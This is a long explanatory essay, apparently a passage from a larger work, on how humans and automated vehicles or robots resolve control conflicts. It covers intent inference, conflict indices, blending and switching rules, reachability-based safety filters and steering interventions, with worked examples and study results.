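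An invented calculation shows how much weight one answer deserves. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. If the agent's errors are independent of the car's, a "No" divides the odds by 19:

odds after the answer = 4/1 × 1/19 = 4/19

This leaves a 17 per cent chance that the signals are on. Even with a helper who is right 19 times out of 20, the car should drive on only if passing a bus with its signals on is less than about five times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. Most people would consider it far worse than that, since children may be crossing the road. The car could keep waiting or ask a second agent.

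Waiting can also disrupt traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in December 2025 when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. A car that waits whenever it is uncertain would cause such blockages more often. But waiting behind one school bus causes little disruption, and the uncertainty ends when the bus withdraws its stop arms.

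The NTSB is also examining a pass on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A remote agent's error in one incident does not explain the others, and the 19 passes before the recall may have had several causes. Waymo met with the school district in December to review data on light patterns, which suggests that it saw signal recognition as at least part of the problem.

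### Conflicts that leave no report

Accident reports are a poor sample of conflicts. Investigators usually start work after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt, so they rarely examine a disagreement that one side resolved correctly. The four cases are therefore weak evidence that pilots should trust TCAS, distrust flight computers and never rely on a remote helper.

Suppose pilots disregard TCAS instructions 1,000 times and are right in 900 of these cases. If 2 per cent of their 100 mistakes end in an accident, investigators will write two reports, both about pilots who were wrong. They would write the same two reports if pilots had disregarded only 100 instructions and been wrong every time. Readers can learn from the reports how the mistakes happened, but not whether pilots who disregard TCAS are usually right or always wrong.

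The Qantas case has better figures than most. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, the ATSB knew of no other occasion when this design limitation had made an aircraft pitch down. The faulty type of unit had produced similar spikes only three times in 128 million hours of operation. One of those times was in September 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft failed without upsetting the flight. These figures show that the failure was rare, but they don't measure how often flight computers correctly prevent a pilot from stalling an aircraft, which any comparison between pilots and computers would also need to include.

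Researchers would need records of ordinary operations to fill this gap. The interim report on the 2001 near-collision proposed studying what happens when TCAS issues instructions, and Japan's aviation authority then began to do so. For cars, the equivalent would be a record of every time a driver overrides automatic braking or switches off lane keeping. Even complete records would only count disagreements. A driver may switch off lane keeping because it follows old road markings or because its correct warnings are annoying, and the records would count both cases the same way. To find out how often each side is right, researchers would have to establish what the driver and the car had detected and what each was trying to do, including in the many cases where nothing went wrong.

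## How can each side find out why the other disagrees?

An operator and a machine pushing against each other have seconds to find out what the other has detected and what it is trying to do, whereas accident investigators can take months. Often the force is the only information either side has. If an operator pushes a stick forward against a repulsive force, the push alone doesn't show whether the operator has recognised the obstacle as grass, wants to touch it, or has made a mistake. The operator feels how hard the motor pushes and in which direction, but not the sensor reading or the rule behind the push.

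### A measure of conflict that ignores its cause

The simulation by Varga and colleagues includes a "conflict index", a number between 0 and 1 that software calculates from the two inputs. It combines two measures. Opposition compares the directions of the inputs and effort mismatch compares their strengths. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the formulas are:

opposition = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between the inputs)

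effort mismatch = difference between the strengths / sum of the strengths

Suppose the operator pushes forward with a strength of 3 and the machine pushes back with a strength of 1. Opposition is 1, its maximum, and effort mismatch is 2/4, or 0.5. The paper gives each measure a weight of 4 and adds a term for the total energy of the inputs, which is the sum of their squares, in this case 10:

score = 1 / (energy + 0.01) + 4 × opposition + 4 × mismatch ≈ 0.1 + 4 + 2 = 6.1

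index = 1 / (1 + e^−score) ≈ 0.998

The index is 0.998 whether the rover has stopped for tall grass or for a box the operator wants to push aside, because the formula contains nothing about the object or the operator's reasons.

The machine then responds by "goal yielding", which means that it moves its own goal towards the human's at every time step:

new machine goal = (1 − λ) × old machine goal + λ × human goal

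The share λ is 0.02 times the index, so a stronger conflict makes the machine yield faster. At the maximum rate, the gap between the goals would halve about every 0.9 seconds. The simulation gives the machine the human's goal, but in practice the machine has to get it some other way, and Varga and colleagues suggest an interface.

The index also can never fall below 0.5 with the printed formula, because none of the terms is negative. The first term grows as the inputs shrink and reaches 100 when neither side pushes, which makes the index practically 1. If both sides push forward with a strength of 3, the index is still 0.51. Yet according to the paper, the first term is meant to reduce the effect of noisy disagreement between weak inputs, and the index falls to zero once the machine has yielded. A minus sign in front of the term would produce that result, so the printed sign may be a mistake.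 Even with the minus sign, two partners who both push forward with a strength of 3 would score 0.49.

With the formula as printed, the machine gives up its goal at at least half the maximum rate even when there is no conflict. Any constant positive λ would also have brought the two goals together, so their convergence in the simulation is not evidence that the index detects conflicts well. Varga and colleagues plan tests with people and an extension to uncertain goals. They also describe a component that would use data about the surroundings and past behaviour, for example to recognise that an operator keeps hitting the same object in the same place. Such data could help explain a conflict, but the simulation does not include any.

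### Estimating the goal from the person's actions

If nobody has told the machine the person's goal, it can try to estimate the goal from the person's actions. This is called intent inference. A common method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that suit their goal:

probability of an action, given a goal ∝ e^(β × value of the action for that goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The parameter β sets how consistently the person acts in the software's model. At zero, the modeled person acts at random, and at very high values they make no mistakes. The software then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after every action.

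Take the robot arm between a cup and a bowl, with software that starts from a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the cup. Suppose β is such that the software expects 80 per cent of joystick pushes to go towards the object the user wants. A push towards the bowl is then four times as likely from someone who wants the bowl as from someone who wants the cup, so each push multiplies the odds by four:

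| Pushes towards the bowl | Odds of bowl to cup | Probability of bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 1 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| 2 | 32 to 3 | 91% |
| 3 | 128 to 3 | 98% |

Software can adjust its help according to how certain this estimate is. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a method that does this for a robot that retrieves objects from a bin. The method reduced retrieval time by at least 61 per cent and the user's control input by at least 60 per cent compared with two methods that adjust help according to distance. One of these often left users to steer alone even near the right object, because the objects lay close together. The other had to be given the target beforehand.

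The robot's position also affects how quickly the software can identify the goal. If the cup and the bowl are both to the right, a push to the right doesn't show which one the user wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for positions where different goals call for different actions. A robot can move to such a position so that the person's next move reveals more about their goal.

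### Goals that are not on the list

Intent-inference software can only choose from its list of candidate goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes the choice of candidates as critical, since a person in a kitchen might want to open the oven, clean a plate, pour coffee or do many other things. Suppose the user wants a spoon that is not on the list, and it lies behind a bowl that is. Every push towards the spoon raises the probability that the software assigns to the bowl, and the conflict becomes apparent only when the arm stops at the bowl.

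The user may also be unable to correct the robot. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) examined a widely used method in which the user's input updates the software's estimate of the goal, and the software then selects the movement. They prove that, in a simplified setting without obstacles, the user cannot steer the robot out of the region spanned by the listed goals. If the list contains only a cup and a bowl, this region is the straight line between them. If the robot starts outside the region, the software drives it there whatever the user does. Once the robot is inside, the user can only shift an invisible target that it follows. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

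They also found a problem with "runaway" goal confidence. The method adds up evidence without limit, so a user who changes their mind has to push towards the new goal for as long as they pushed towards the old one. If the user in the example has pushed towards the bowl for ten seconds, they need to push towards the cup for about ten seconds before the software considers the cup more likely. By then the arm may already have picked up the bowl. The original method has no safeguard against this because it assumes that users never change their goals.

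Aronson and Short propose multiplying the accumulated evidence by a factor k between 0 and 1 at each update, so that older pushes gradually count for less. With k at 0.9, seven pushes towards the cup would be enough in this example, however long the user had pushed towards the bowl. They have analysed this remedy mathematically but not tested it with users. In earlier work, they found that people explore how an assistive system behaves and change their inputs to get what they want from it. A user might learn to exaggerate the first push, and the software would then treat a deliberate attempt to influence its estimate as a natural movement.

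### When a detour looks like a new goal

An obstacle that only the user has noticed can also mislead intent inference. Suppose the user has pushed three times towards the bowl, so the software puts the probability that the bowl is the goal at 98 per cent. The user then notices a glass vase that the camera has missed, and pushes three times the other way to get around it. The odds on the bowl return to 2 to 3, and the software starts to help the arm towards the cup. The user has wanted the bowl all along, but the software has mistaken a difference in information for a difference in goals, and its help now creates a second conflict.

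Software that gives less weight to older evidence responds faster when a person changes their mind, but it is also more likely to mistake a detour for a change of mind.

One remedy is to have the software estimate how well its model predicts the person's movements. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as the software's confidence in its own model instead of a measure of how rational the person is. When the person's movements fit none of the predictions well, β falls and the predictions become more uncertain.

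For the six pushes around the vase, three in each direction, the 80 per cent model gives a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2³, or about 0.004, whichever object the user wants. If the pushes were unrelated to the two goals, the probability would be 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Starting from even odds, the software should assign a 79 per cent probability that its model does not explain the user's behaviour, which gives it a reason to stop steering towards either object.

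Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a drone that has to avoid a walking person but doesn't share control of a vehicle with them. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, so the people could not react to it. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's software had no data about. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while drones with a fixed high or fixed low confidence came closer to the person. In another set-up, people walked to a destination that was not on the software's list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

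Confidence falls in both situations, so the software can't tell from a low value whether its model lacks an obstacle or a goal. It can still become more cautious or ask for help instead of adopting the wrong explanation. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the same idea to people who push a robot arm to correct its movement. The robot estimates whether any of the objectives it considers could explain the correction.

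Software can also treat the detour as evidence about the surroundings. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) uses the behaviour of human drivers to fill in the parts of an automated vehicle's map that its own sensors cannot detect. If a driver slows down beside a parked lorry, for example, a pedestrian may be in front of it. The paper reports that the method significantly improved awareness of the surroundings in driving experiments and on real-world data. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extends the method to several drivers at once, in real time.

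The robot arm's software would need to consider whether the three pushes away from the bowl mean that the user has changed their mind or is avoiding an undetected object. Suppose users change their minds in 1 of 50 reaching movements, and an undetected object is in the way in 1 of 20. If both explain the pushes equally well, the hidden object is 2.5 times as likely, with a probability of 71 per cent if these are the only explanations. The next few pushes should show which is right, since a user who is avoiding a vase will turn back towards the bowl after passing it. Until then, the software has to keep both explanations open. If it assumes the user wants the cup and pulls the arm there, the user has to push against it, and those pushes are no longer simple evidence of where the user was going.

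### Recognising a conflict from forces

When a person and a robot hold the same object, the robot can also analyse how their forces interact. In *Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot arm move a 2.5-kilogram box together, with force sensors at both ends. The researchers gave the robot a target and showed the person a target on a screen. The person's target sometimes differed from the robot's or changed during the movement.

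Researchers used recordings of eight people to train a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer. It was 88.8 per cent accurate at distinguishing between working in harmony, a conflict over direction and a conflict over where to stop. The test data came from the same eight people as the training data, so this figure does not show how well the program would work with other people.

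In a second experiment with six participants, the robot helped actively while the program detected harmony and followed the person passively when it detected a conflict. On average, people needed 42.7 per cent less force with this adaptive robot than with one that always followed, and 30.6 per cent less than with one that always kept to its own target. In runs without a conflict, people needed less force with the robot that kept to its target than with the adaptive robot, because the adaptive robot began each run as a follower.

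The recordings also show why it is hard to detect a conflict from the direction of force alone. Even when the partners were in harmony, the robot's force could point against the movement, which Al-Saadi and colleagues attribute to delays in the partners' reactions to each other. A measure that counts every pair of opposing forces as a conflict, such as the torque measure that Scholtens and colleagues used for steering, would have raised a false alarm. The opposition term in the conflict index partly shares this problem.

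The program's categories describe what the partners disagree about, but not why. All the conflicts in its training data arose from the targets the researchers assigned, so the data included no examples of people avoiding something the robot had missed. Al-Saadi and colleagues expect their approach to work with obstacles too, because the person can steer around them while the robot follows.

The difficulty comes when the robot stops following. It waits until the direction of the person's force has been steady for 30 measurements (about a quarter of a second at the sensors' rate of 125 a second), then draws a line in that direction to the edge of its workspace and treats the end of the line as the new target. A person who walks the box around a chair in a few straight stretches could therefore give the robot several targets they never had. More training data might help if people push differently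 when they avoid an obstacle than when they head for a new target, but if the forces are the same, the robot cannot tell the two apart from force alone.

### Showing what the machine has detected

The human also needs to find out why the machine is pushing. In *Increasing Acceptance of Haptic Feedback on UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing Force Fields*, Ho, Borst and colleagues (2017) tried to explain the force field around the Delft helicopter by drawing it on the operator's map display. One version showed the outline of the field, with white, yellow or red dots on any obstacle inside it to mark low, medium or maximum risk. A line from the helicopter showed the direction and strength of the push on the stick. A simpler version showed a circle of fixed size with coloured lines pointing to the obstacles.

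A display like this could help an operator tell the two kinds of conflict apart. If red dots appear where the camera shows only steam, the system has detected something that is not there. If the dots lie on the wall the operator wants to inspect, the system has located the wall correctly, and the push comes from its rule about distance.

Ho and colleagues measured how twelve men flew through a simulated city with each version and with no visualisation, but did not test whether operators could make this diagnosis. There were 26 collisions in 108 runs: 7 without a visualisation, 10 with the outline and 9 with the circle. Neither version significantly changed safety, performance or workload. According to the abstract, the visualisations led to higher acceptance, but in the results section the increase is not significant. *Increasing Acceptance of Haptic Feedback in UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing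 Force Fields* (2018) also reports on twelve participants, who likewise preferred to fly with the visualisations.

The participants' comments are more encouraging. They used the outline to anticipate when the push would begin, and rated it significantly better than the circle at explaining the system. Some said it let them fly closer to walls, although the flight data did not confirm this. Operators preferred the circle in a long, narrow corridor, where 15 of the 26 collisions happened, because the outline filled the screen with so many dots that they found it hard to judge their distance from the walls.

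Vreugdenhil (2019), in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, tested a different display with 26 drivers in a simulator. Cubes appeared in their lane, either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead, and a motor turned the wheel to help them swerve. Curved lines on the road showed the path the car was on and the sharpest turns it could make at its speed. A line turned red if following it would soon take the car off the road. The table compares the motor's guidance with and without these lines. "Conflicting work" combines how hard the driver and motor opposed each other with how far the wheel turned while they did so.

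| | Guidance only | Guidance and display |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting work, cube 1.85 s ahead | 41.7 Nm | 40.1 Nm |
| Conflicting work, cube 3.7 s ahead | 3.01 Nm | 2.78 Nm |
| Time in conflict, cube 1.85 s ahead | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Time in conflict, cube 3.7 s ahead | 37.3% | 39.7% |

With the display, drivers worked less against the motor but spent more time in conflict with it. Both effects were small but statistically significant. Average acceptance rose from 7.6 to 8.2 out of 10, but this change was not significant. Vreugdenhil notes that a display showing every feasible path makes people more likely to disagree with a system that favours only one. This is a drawback if the system is right, but it could help drivers intervene if the system fails. The experiment could not show this benefit because the guidance never failed.

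Drivers learned more from the lines about what the car could do, but not why the motor was turning the wheel. Vreugdenhil deliberately left out the path the software was following, and the display did not mark the cubes the software was steering around.

A machine can also show its estimate of the user's goal through its movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistive arm whose software has inferred that the user wants a tissue, while a cup lies in the same direction. If the arm takes the most efficient path, the user cannot tell which object it is heading for. The proposed method chooses a path that serves the goal but points clearly to the tissue and away from the cup, so a user who wants the cup can object early. Movement can communicate only a little, such as which object the software has selected. It cannot show that the software has failed to detect a vase.

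### Asking directly

A question can settle what the machine would otherwise have to infer from movements. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the user of a wheelchair with a robot arm ask why the robot will not do something. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in several steps:

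- Does the robot's database contain this type of object?
- Can the robot carry out the action after all?
- Has the robot detected the object in the current scene?
- Does an unmet condition block the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The program answers with the first mismatch it finds. For example, the robot may explain that it cannot open a drawer because its records list the drawer as open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the program corrects the record. If the robot has not detected an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

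Besch and colleagues tested the program on 40 prepared cases, three times each. It correctly explained undetected objects every time and unmet conditions 78.8 per cent of the time, and 78.1 per cent of its suggestions for a better view were correct. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database. A kitchen cabinet, for example, was named after an IKEA product, and the language model sometimes misidentified it as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92.4 per cent. A model that had only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse, so plausible explanations can't replace access to the robot's actual records. No users have tested the system yet.

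The method deals with differences in what the user and the robot know, and Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work. The robot could perhaps treat a ban on touching boxes as another unmet condition and give the rule as its reason, but the user could not correct that condition by supplying a fact. Letting the user correct records is also risky, because the program overwrites an unmet condition on the user's word. If the user is wrong about the drawer, the robot will then be wrong too, as happened when the remote agent in Austin told the Waymo that the school bus had no active signals.

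The machine can also start the exchange. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) adds a step in which one side proposes an action and the other responds before anyone carries it out. The rover could report that it has detected something solid two metres ahead and first ask what the operator sees. Asking only whether to continue would reveal little, because the operator might say "yes" for both grass and a box. If the answer is "grass", the software can add this to its data. If the rover still won't move with that information, its settings also need attention. If the answer is "a box, and I want to push it", the two sides agree on the facts and the obstacle is the rule against contact.

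Each question takes time and interrupts the operator. In the rover example, when the software estimates a 70 per cent chance of "solid", a reliable answer is worth 3 points, the same as a close look with the camera. The software should therefore ask only if the delay and interruption would lose fewer than 3 points. If it estimates a 99 per cent chance of "solid", an answer is worth only 0.1 points, assuming that estimate is well founded.

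An answer also has to come before the last moment at which the machine can still brake. With the Delft parameters, the operator has 2.3 seconds between the first push on the stick and that moment at 5 metres per second, and 3.5 seconds at 1 metre per second. A trained operator might be able to press one of two buttons in that time, but a spoken exchange about the contents of a database would take too long. The drivers who had about one second to react to pedestrians and deer could not have answered any question.

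A rover that can stop safely or a drone hovering at a safe distance can wait as long as it needs to for an answer. When stopping is dangerous, the software has to ask earlier. Before an inspection flight, for example, it can ask whether the operator will need to approach a surface, and which one. This settles in advance the conflicts over goals that the designers have anticipated, but it cannot prepare the software for an unexpected cloud of steam.

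## Who should give way, and by what rule?

When there is no time to ask a question, or the answer does not resolve the disagreement, the system needs a rule for arbitrating between the two conflicting inputs. The rule usually has to work without information about why they conflict. The simplest rules always favour the same side. An operator with complete authority can drive through grass and push boxes aside but can also hit a wall, whereas a machine with complete authority avoids the wall but also stops for grass and boxes. Goal yielding, in which the machine gradually adopts the human's goal, also lets the human prevail, but more slowly. Most designers look for a rule between these extremes.

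### Averaging the two inputs

Linear blending is input mixing by weighted average. Trautman, in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes it as the de facto standard for combining human and machine commands, especially in assistive wheelchairs. It works well when their intentions nearly match. If the operator steers 10 degrees left and the software 14, then 12 degrees will work for both.

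It fails when an obstacle has two good ways round it. Imagine a robot heading for a pillar. The operator steers 30 degrees to the left and the software 30 degrees to the right, and either course would clear the pillar. With equal weights, and left counted as negative, the result is

0.5 × (−30°) + 0.5 × 30° = 0°

Suppose a human steers a robot 30 degrees to one side of a pillar while its autonomous controller steers 30 degrees to the other. If the two commands are averaged with equal weights, the robot drives straight into the pillar. Other weights help only if they are very unequal. If *w* is the human's share of control, the robot steers 30 − 60*w* degrees toward the controller's side. If the pillar blocks every course within 20 degrees of straight ahead, the robot hits it for every *w* between one sixth and five sixths.

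The average leads into the pillar whatever the cause of the conflict. The operator may prefer the left because there is something to inspect on that side, or because the right-hand passage is blocked further on.

Averaging also works badly when one side wants to drive on and the other wants to stop, because the robot then drives on at half speed. That is a tolerable compromise in front of tall grass, but in front of a wall it only delays the collision. Driving into a cardboard box at half speed breaks the rule against contact just as full speed would.

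Many designers add a collision guard, which ignores any human command that the software classifies as unsafe. Trautman uses two thought experiments to show the drawback. In one, a distracted operator steers towards a low obstacle that only the robot's laser has detected, and the guard prevents a collision. In the other, a crowd waiting for a lift stands between the robot and a separate service lift. The operator hears that the crowd's lift is coming and directs the robot straight ahead, because the crowd is about to clear. The guard rejects the command, and the robot swerves to the edge of the hallway, where people trap it as they move into their lift. Both are information-gathering conflicts, and the guard overrides the operator in both, although the operator is right in the second.

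### Comparing whole routes

Trautman's alternative, called generalized shared control, compares possible futures instead of averaging commands. The software considers several routes the robot could take, several the operator might intend, and predictions of how people and obstacles will move. It assigns a probability to each combination of the three, then sends the robot along its route from the most probable combination. Combinations in which the robot's route and the operator's intended route pass the pillar on different sides get a low probability.

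A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. The software gives the right-hand route 60 per cent and the left-hand route 40 per cent, because the right is slightly shorter. From the joystick it estimates a 90 per cent chance that the operator wants to go left. If it considers only the combinations in which both go the same way, the scores are

left: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

right: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

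The robot takes its second-best route, to the left, because it is nearly as good as the robot's best route and suits the operator much better. This resolves a mild intention conflict, in which both sides accept the same routes but rank them differently.

It can also resolve some conflicts over data. In Trautman's example, a car has to merge into heavy traffic. Its software rates every gap as risky, so on its own the car would wait forever. A driver who has made eye contact with someone in the other lane can steer towards a gap, and this input is enough to make the system choose a route that the software had rated as unlikely but possible.

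The method helps an operator much less when the software has practically ruled out their route. If the left-hand route had a probability of only 0.1 per cent, its score would fall to 0.0009 and the right-hand route would win with 0.0999. That result is correct if a wall blocks the left-hand route, but wrong if the software has mistaken a cloud of steam for a wall. Likewise, if the software forbade contact, the operator could not choose a route through the cardboard box.

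Trautman writes that the method is provably optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement between human and machine. But this optimality depends on the probabilities supplied to the software, and Trautman acknowledges that nobody knows the full distribution in advance, so designers have to approximate it. The comparisons with linear blending are thought experiments rather than tests with users. An earlier version for robots in crowds did well in extensive real-world tests, but it had no operator, so those tests involved no conflict between operator and machine.

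### Switching control to one side

A robot that obeys only one side at a time will not steer between two commands and hit the pillar. But the side without control may take it back, as the operator and the control switcher did repeatedly in the earlier mixed-initiative study. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to reduce such struggles by giving the switcher data about the operator. One program used the operator's head position, recorded by a webcam, to estimate whether they were attending to the screen. Another used the robot's heading and its distance from possible destinations to estimate where the operator was driving it.

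Their switcher, HierEMICS, applies its rules in order of importance, and the first one that fits the situation decides:

1. If the operator is not attending and the robot is driving itself, it continues to do so.
2. If the operator is not attending and the robot is under manual control, the software takes over, unless the robot is standing still while the operator explores an area of interest.
3. If the operator is attending and exploring an area of interest, the operator keeps control.
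4. Otherwise, the software switches control when progress towards the goal is much too slow, except when the robot is reversing.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, once with the older switcher and once with HierEMICS. They had to examine five points of interest in two areas, and at times they also had to solve puzzles that involved rotating objects in their heads. The table gives averages per run:

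| | Older switcher | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches made by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches in total | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in time. The paper gives p = 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant, but the test statistic next to it corresponds to about 0.023, so the printed value is almost certainly a misprint. Ten of the 13 participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with the older switcher. Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the drop in conflicts, because operators had often hit something in a tight space while trying to keep control. Workload did not differ significantly.

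Most of the improvement probably came from preventing intention conflicts that the designers had foreseen. HierEMICS relies on prior knowledge of the area to recognise that someone is exploring. If an operator slows down to squeeze past a box missing from the map, the software has no record of anything there to explore, so the fourth rule could still take control away. The webcam does not solve this problem, because it shows which way the operator is facing but not what they have noticed. Even with the new rules, about four conflicts remained in a run of less than five minutes.

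Panagopoulos and colleagues also mention a scheme that Owan, Garbini and Devasia published in 2017, in which control changes hands only if the side that did not propose the change consents. This prevents either side from seizing control, but it also lets whichever side has control when a conflict begins keep it by withholding consent. The rule would stop a driver from overriding software that had misidentified steam as a wall, and would stop the software from taking over if the driver fell asleep.

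### Leaving the human free until the limit

Another approach is to let the human decide everything until the last point at which the system can still prevent an accident. For the Delft helicopter at 5 metres per second, that point was 14 metres from the wall. Reachability analysis calculates such limits for every combination of position, speed and direction. A car needs many more calculations than the helicopter in this example, because it can steer as well as brake and may have to avoid obstacles of different shapes.

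The analysis gives each situation *x* a safety value V(x):

V(x) = the smaller of g(x) and the highest V that any available action can reach in the next step

Here g(x) is the present safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and it is negative in a collision. V(x) is the smallest margin the vehicle would have if it took the best possible actions from now on. If a car is 10 metres from an obstacle and its best manoeuvre would clear it by half a metre, g is 10 and V is 0.5. If V is negative, no action can prevent a collision.

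A safety filter is software that monitors V and changes the human's command when necessary to keep V from becoming negative. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds. A "last-resort" filter does nothing until V reaches zero, and then replaces the human's command with the safest one available. The paper's own filter limits how quickly V may fall. If the limit were 10 per cent per step and the human's command would take V from 5 to 3, the filter would select the closest command that keeps V at 4.5. It therefore intervenes earlier than the last-resort filter but changes the command less.

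The researchers tested the filters with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, and another five minutes without help. Both filters used the same estimate of V, so they differed only in how they intervened. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their steering, throttle or brakes.

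The gentler filter was active for 30.3 per cent of the driving time and the last-resort filter for 19.7 per cent. But the gentler filter's average change to the drivers' commands was about 40 per cent smaller, and drivers reported a significantly stronger sense of control with it. They also had significantly fewer accidents than drivers without a filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

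People therefore do not necessarily feel most in control when the machine leaves them completely free for as long as possible. In this experiment, the size of the machine's corrections seems to have mattered more than their frequency. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter did not reduce the sense of control compared with driving unassisted, although groups of 25 to 29 people might be too small to show a modest loss.

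The drivers and the filter had little reason to disagree about goals or facts. Most participants had no racing experience, none had an obvious reason to leave the track, and the experiment did not hide hazards from the filter. The study therefore shows how to correct people's mistakes, but not what happens when the filter is wrong. If the function g(x) counts tall grass as an obstacle, V falls as the rover approaches the grass, and the filter stops the rover. In an intention conflict, a filter allows every goal that does not require crossing its boundary. An inspector may fly much closer to a wall than the Delft force field would comfortably allow, but an operator still cannot push a box if g(x) counts contact as a failure.

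Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, use reachability to decide how much authority the machine should have. Their software scores the safety of the car's situation and the driver's current action, each between 0 and 1:

machine's share = (1 − score of the situation) × (1 − score of the driver's action)

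The machine's share is 2 per cent when the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, and 72 per cent when they are 0.1 and 0.2. The designers set a minimum share so that the machine always stays involved.

The steering software was trained in simulation to stay out of situations in which a collision is unavoidable, while keeping its commands close to the driver's. When the simulated driver reacted weakly to an obstacle, the new method avoided a collision in 93.4 per cent of runs, compared with 83.7 and 89.2 per cent for two other methods. When the simulated driver reacted well, all three methods avoided a collision in every run, but the new method's commands differed least from the driver's steering.

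The researchers also tested the method on a real car at 12.5 metres per second, with an obstacle that its system detected only 15 metres, or 1.2 seconds, ahead. The car passed the obstacle with less sideways movement than in a comparison run with another controller, and travelled 4.5 metres further in six seconds. But the comparison run used driver inputs matched from the run with the new method, so the driver could not respond to the other controller's actions. In a more urgent test with two drivers, the new method prevented all collisions, while the other controller let one driver's car scrape the obstacle.

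The final steering command is still a weighted average of two inputs, so it could still fall between left and right. Training the machine to stay close to the driver makes this less likely. A bigger problem for information-gathering conflicts is that the software scores drivers by how well their actions would avoid the obstacle it has detected. A driver who recognises that the obstacle is only steam and drives on gets a low score, and so loses authority despite being right.

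### Stiffening the wheel or cancelling the steering

The designer also has to decide whether the human can overpower the machine once it intervenes. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) distinguishes soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets a determined driver turn it, from hard protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering.

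*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) compared two steering interventions in a driving simulator. The 48 participants approached a slower car and started to change lanes while another vehicle was in their blind spot. For half of them, the system sounded an alert and raised the steering wheel's resistance from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. For the other half, it disconnected the wheel and kept the car in its lane, so the driver controlled only the pedals. (Alzamili has also published on these systems with Itoh, under the name Muslim.)

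Two further situations included hazards that the system could not detect. In one, a fast car approached from behind. In the other, the system prevented a collision with a motorcycle in the blind spot, and then the car ahead suddenly stopped. The driver could see it stop, but the system had no data about it, and it was almost impossible to avoid a collision by braking alone. The table shows how often the drivers crashed:

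| | Stiffened wheel | Cancelled steering |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazards: crash with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Detectable hazards: crash with the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazards involved: crash with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazards involved: crash with the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Cancelling the driver's steering prevented every sideways crash when only the machine had detected the danger. When the driver also had to avoid a hazard the machine had missed, cancelling the steering led to more than twice as many crashes with the car ahead as stiffening the wheel did. Drivers with the stiffened wheel also braked sooner. Alzamili suggests they did so because they could feel the intervention while still being able to steer, whereas the automatic steering may have distracted the other drivers.

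The motorcycle case is a problem for any rule that gives control to whichever side is right. The software was right that the next lane was occupied, and the driver was right that the car could not simply stay where it was. Neither had enough information to steer safely alone. The stiffened wheel at least let the driver combine the two facts, for example by waiting for the motorcycle to move clear or by using less of the next lane.

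In a second experiment, Alzamili tested a system that adapted to what the driver could probably see. It stiffened the wheel if part of the other car was visible through the window or in a mirror, and cancelled the steering only if the car was hidden in the blind spot. Forty people drove with this system, with one of the two fixed systems, or without help. Cancelling the steering in every case prevented the most crashes, but drivers trusted and accepted the adaptive system more.

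This rule is sensible for an information-gathering conflict because it gives the machine more authority where the driver is likely to lack data. But a driver who does not check the mirror will miss a car that is visible in it. The hazards in all four test situations were also real, so the experiment favored systems that intervened and did not test the effects of false alarms.

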